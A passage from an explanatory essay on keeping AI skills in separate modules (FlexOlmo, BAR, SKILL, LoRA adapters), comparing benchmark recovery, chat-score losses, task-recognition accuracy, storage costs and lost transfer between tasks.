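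FlexOlmo's modules learned by predicting ordinary text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that strict separation fails when modules have to learn new behaviour. With the shared layers frozen, a module for using software tools scored 20.3, barely better than without the training, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a tool call. It scored 46.4 once they unfroze the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until they unfroze the attention layers too.

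Their method, BAR, therefore lets every module change the shared layers during RL and averages the different versions afterwards. This means it still uses weight merging for the shared layers, alongside experts and a router. The router then trains on 5% of the SFT examples.

| | Initial model | Specialist at its own job | Joined model (BAR) | One model retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
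| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Chat | 48.9 | no specialist | 38.7 | 43.2 |

The recovery rate over the four new skills is 99%. That is higher than in any of the merging or distillation experiments with several language tasks, excluding those that gave the combined model extra training or a weak specialist to beat. But the chat score fell by 10 points, although Morrison and colleagues claim that existing skills don't suffer. It fell even though the combined model kept the initial model's feedforward parts, frozen, as a fifth expert. Every specialist had already lost 6 to 11 points on chat before the merge, so most of the damage came from training the modules rather than joining them.

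Separate modules still need replay. When the mathematics module trained on mathematical examples alone, its chat score dropped to 15.7. Mixing in general examples kept the score at 40.9.

### Recognising the task

SKILL's recogniser became less accurate as the number of tasks grew. Ge and colleagues fitted a straight line to one version's accuracy, $0.952 - 0.0012\,T$ for $T$ tasks. At 500 tasks, a number they consider realistic, the line gives an accuracy of only 35%, and it reaches zero near 800. A straight line is a crude forecast, and some confusions are harmless, such as sending a picture of a bicycle to another task that also includes bicycles. Still, the trend gives little reason to expect that the approach can grow to thousands or millions of tasks, as Laurent Itti, one of the researchers, hopes.

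The problem is often easier for a working collective, because it has a record of which client sent a request and which tools the job uses. It needs a recogniser mainly for requests without this information.

### Storage and running costs

In SKILL's most compact version, which leaves out the biases, each task adds 813 kilobytes, about half for the final layer and half for the summary. Adding 10,000 tasks takes 8.1 gigabytes, which is 89 times the size of the common network but still small enough for a phone.

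Language models need more storage. A LoRA adapter of the size described above that modifies four matrices in each of 32 layers has 16.8 million weights and takes up 34 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Ten thousand of these adapters take up about 336 gigabytes. A base model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and 10,000 complete copies of it would take up 140 terabytes. At 2 bits per weight, each adapter could hold about 33,000 lessons of 1,000 bits, and total capacity grows with every new task because each task adds an adapter.

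Full experts are much larger. Adding seven modules to FlexOlmo increased its size from 7 to 37 billion weights, about 4.3 billion per module. At that rate, 10,000 modules would take up 86 terabytes.

The computation per request stays constant as modules are added only if the router can leave most of them idle, so a system that has to run nearly every module for every token can't grow to thousands of tasks. FlexOlmo's performance on a general-knowledge test levelled off with four of its eight experts active. BAR scored 49.1 with all five experts active, 48.2 with four and 36.8 with three. Its mathematics score fell from 55.1 with four experts to 19.5 with three.

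### Lost help between tasks

Keeping lessons in private modules can lose much of the benefit that tasks get from each other. In Branch-Train-MiX, training on mathematics alone raised the Llama model's score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0. A code adapter trained separately would get none of this benefit. In BAR's table, the model retrained on everything beat the code specialist by 9 points, which may reflect the same loss. But that model was also trained differently, so shared lessons may explain only part of the difference.

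Developers can recover some of the benefit by starting a new module from a copy of an older module's weights. When Ge and colleagues did this for indoor scenes, using the weights of similar classes in an older task, accuracy rose from 52% to 71% with three training pictures per class, but only from 86% to 89% with all the training pictures. The developer has to find a suitable older module first, and later improvements to that module don't reach the new one.

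A software contract needs both law and code, but SKILL loads only one module at a time. A language model can load two LoRA adapters together, but adding both to the frozen weights is the same as adding two task vectors, so it causes the same interference as merging. Training an adapter for every combination isn't practical, because 10,000 tasks form about 50 million pairs.

Routing by token is more promising, since one answer can draw on different experts for different words and layers. On a broad set of exam questions, FlexOlmo scored 45.1, compared with 42.0 for its best specialist. But distilled models with two skills often failed to combine them, and a router that has seen legal texts and code only separately may also struggle with a task that needs both.

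### Whether this is still one model

An earlier method, Branch-Train-Merge, kept its specialists as complete models and averaged their predictions. Sukhbaatar and colleagues object that this leaves no unified model to train further. Branch-Train-MiX, FlexOlmo and BAR each produce a single network that a developer can continue to train as a whole. A frozen model with 10,000 adapters is more like a collection of specialists that share most of their weights. Every copy can load every lesson, as in Hinton's picture, but learning to draft contracts doesn't make the system better at tax returns.

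The greatest practical advantage for a collective is control over individual lessons. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module from FlexOlmo, news writing got worse and unrelated skills hardly changed. A company could therefore withdraw a module that had learned from careless work. Replacing BAR's code module with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and lowered no other score by more than half a point. Adding a module also avoids retraining on the old domains. If each domain takes one unit of training, adding 100 domains one at a time takes 100 units with separate modules and 5,050 with full retraining after each addition.

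This saving lasts only until the base model is replaced. Each module is fitted to the network it was trained with, so upgrading BAR's initial model means retraining every module. A company that replaces its base model twice a year would have to repeat all 10,000 lessons each time, and would need to have kept the training data.

A collective can keep some lessons separate and share others. Learning one client's unusual requirements rarely helps with other work, and merging weights tends to erase what was learned, so these lessons suit a small adapter that the system loads only for that client. Skills that many jobs use, such as programming or careful reading, benefit more from shared weights, because every copy gets any improvement.
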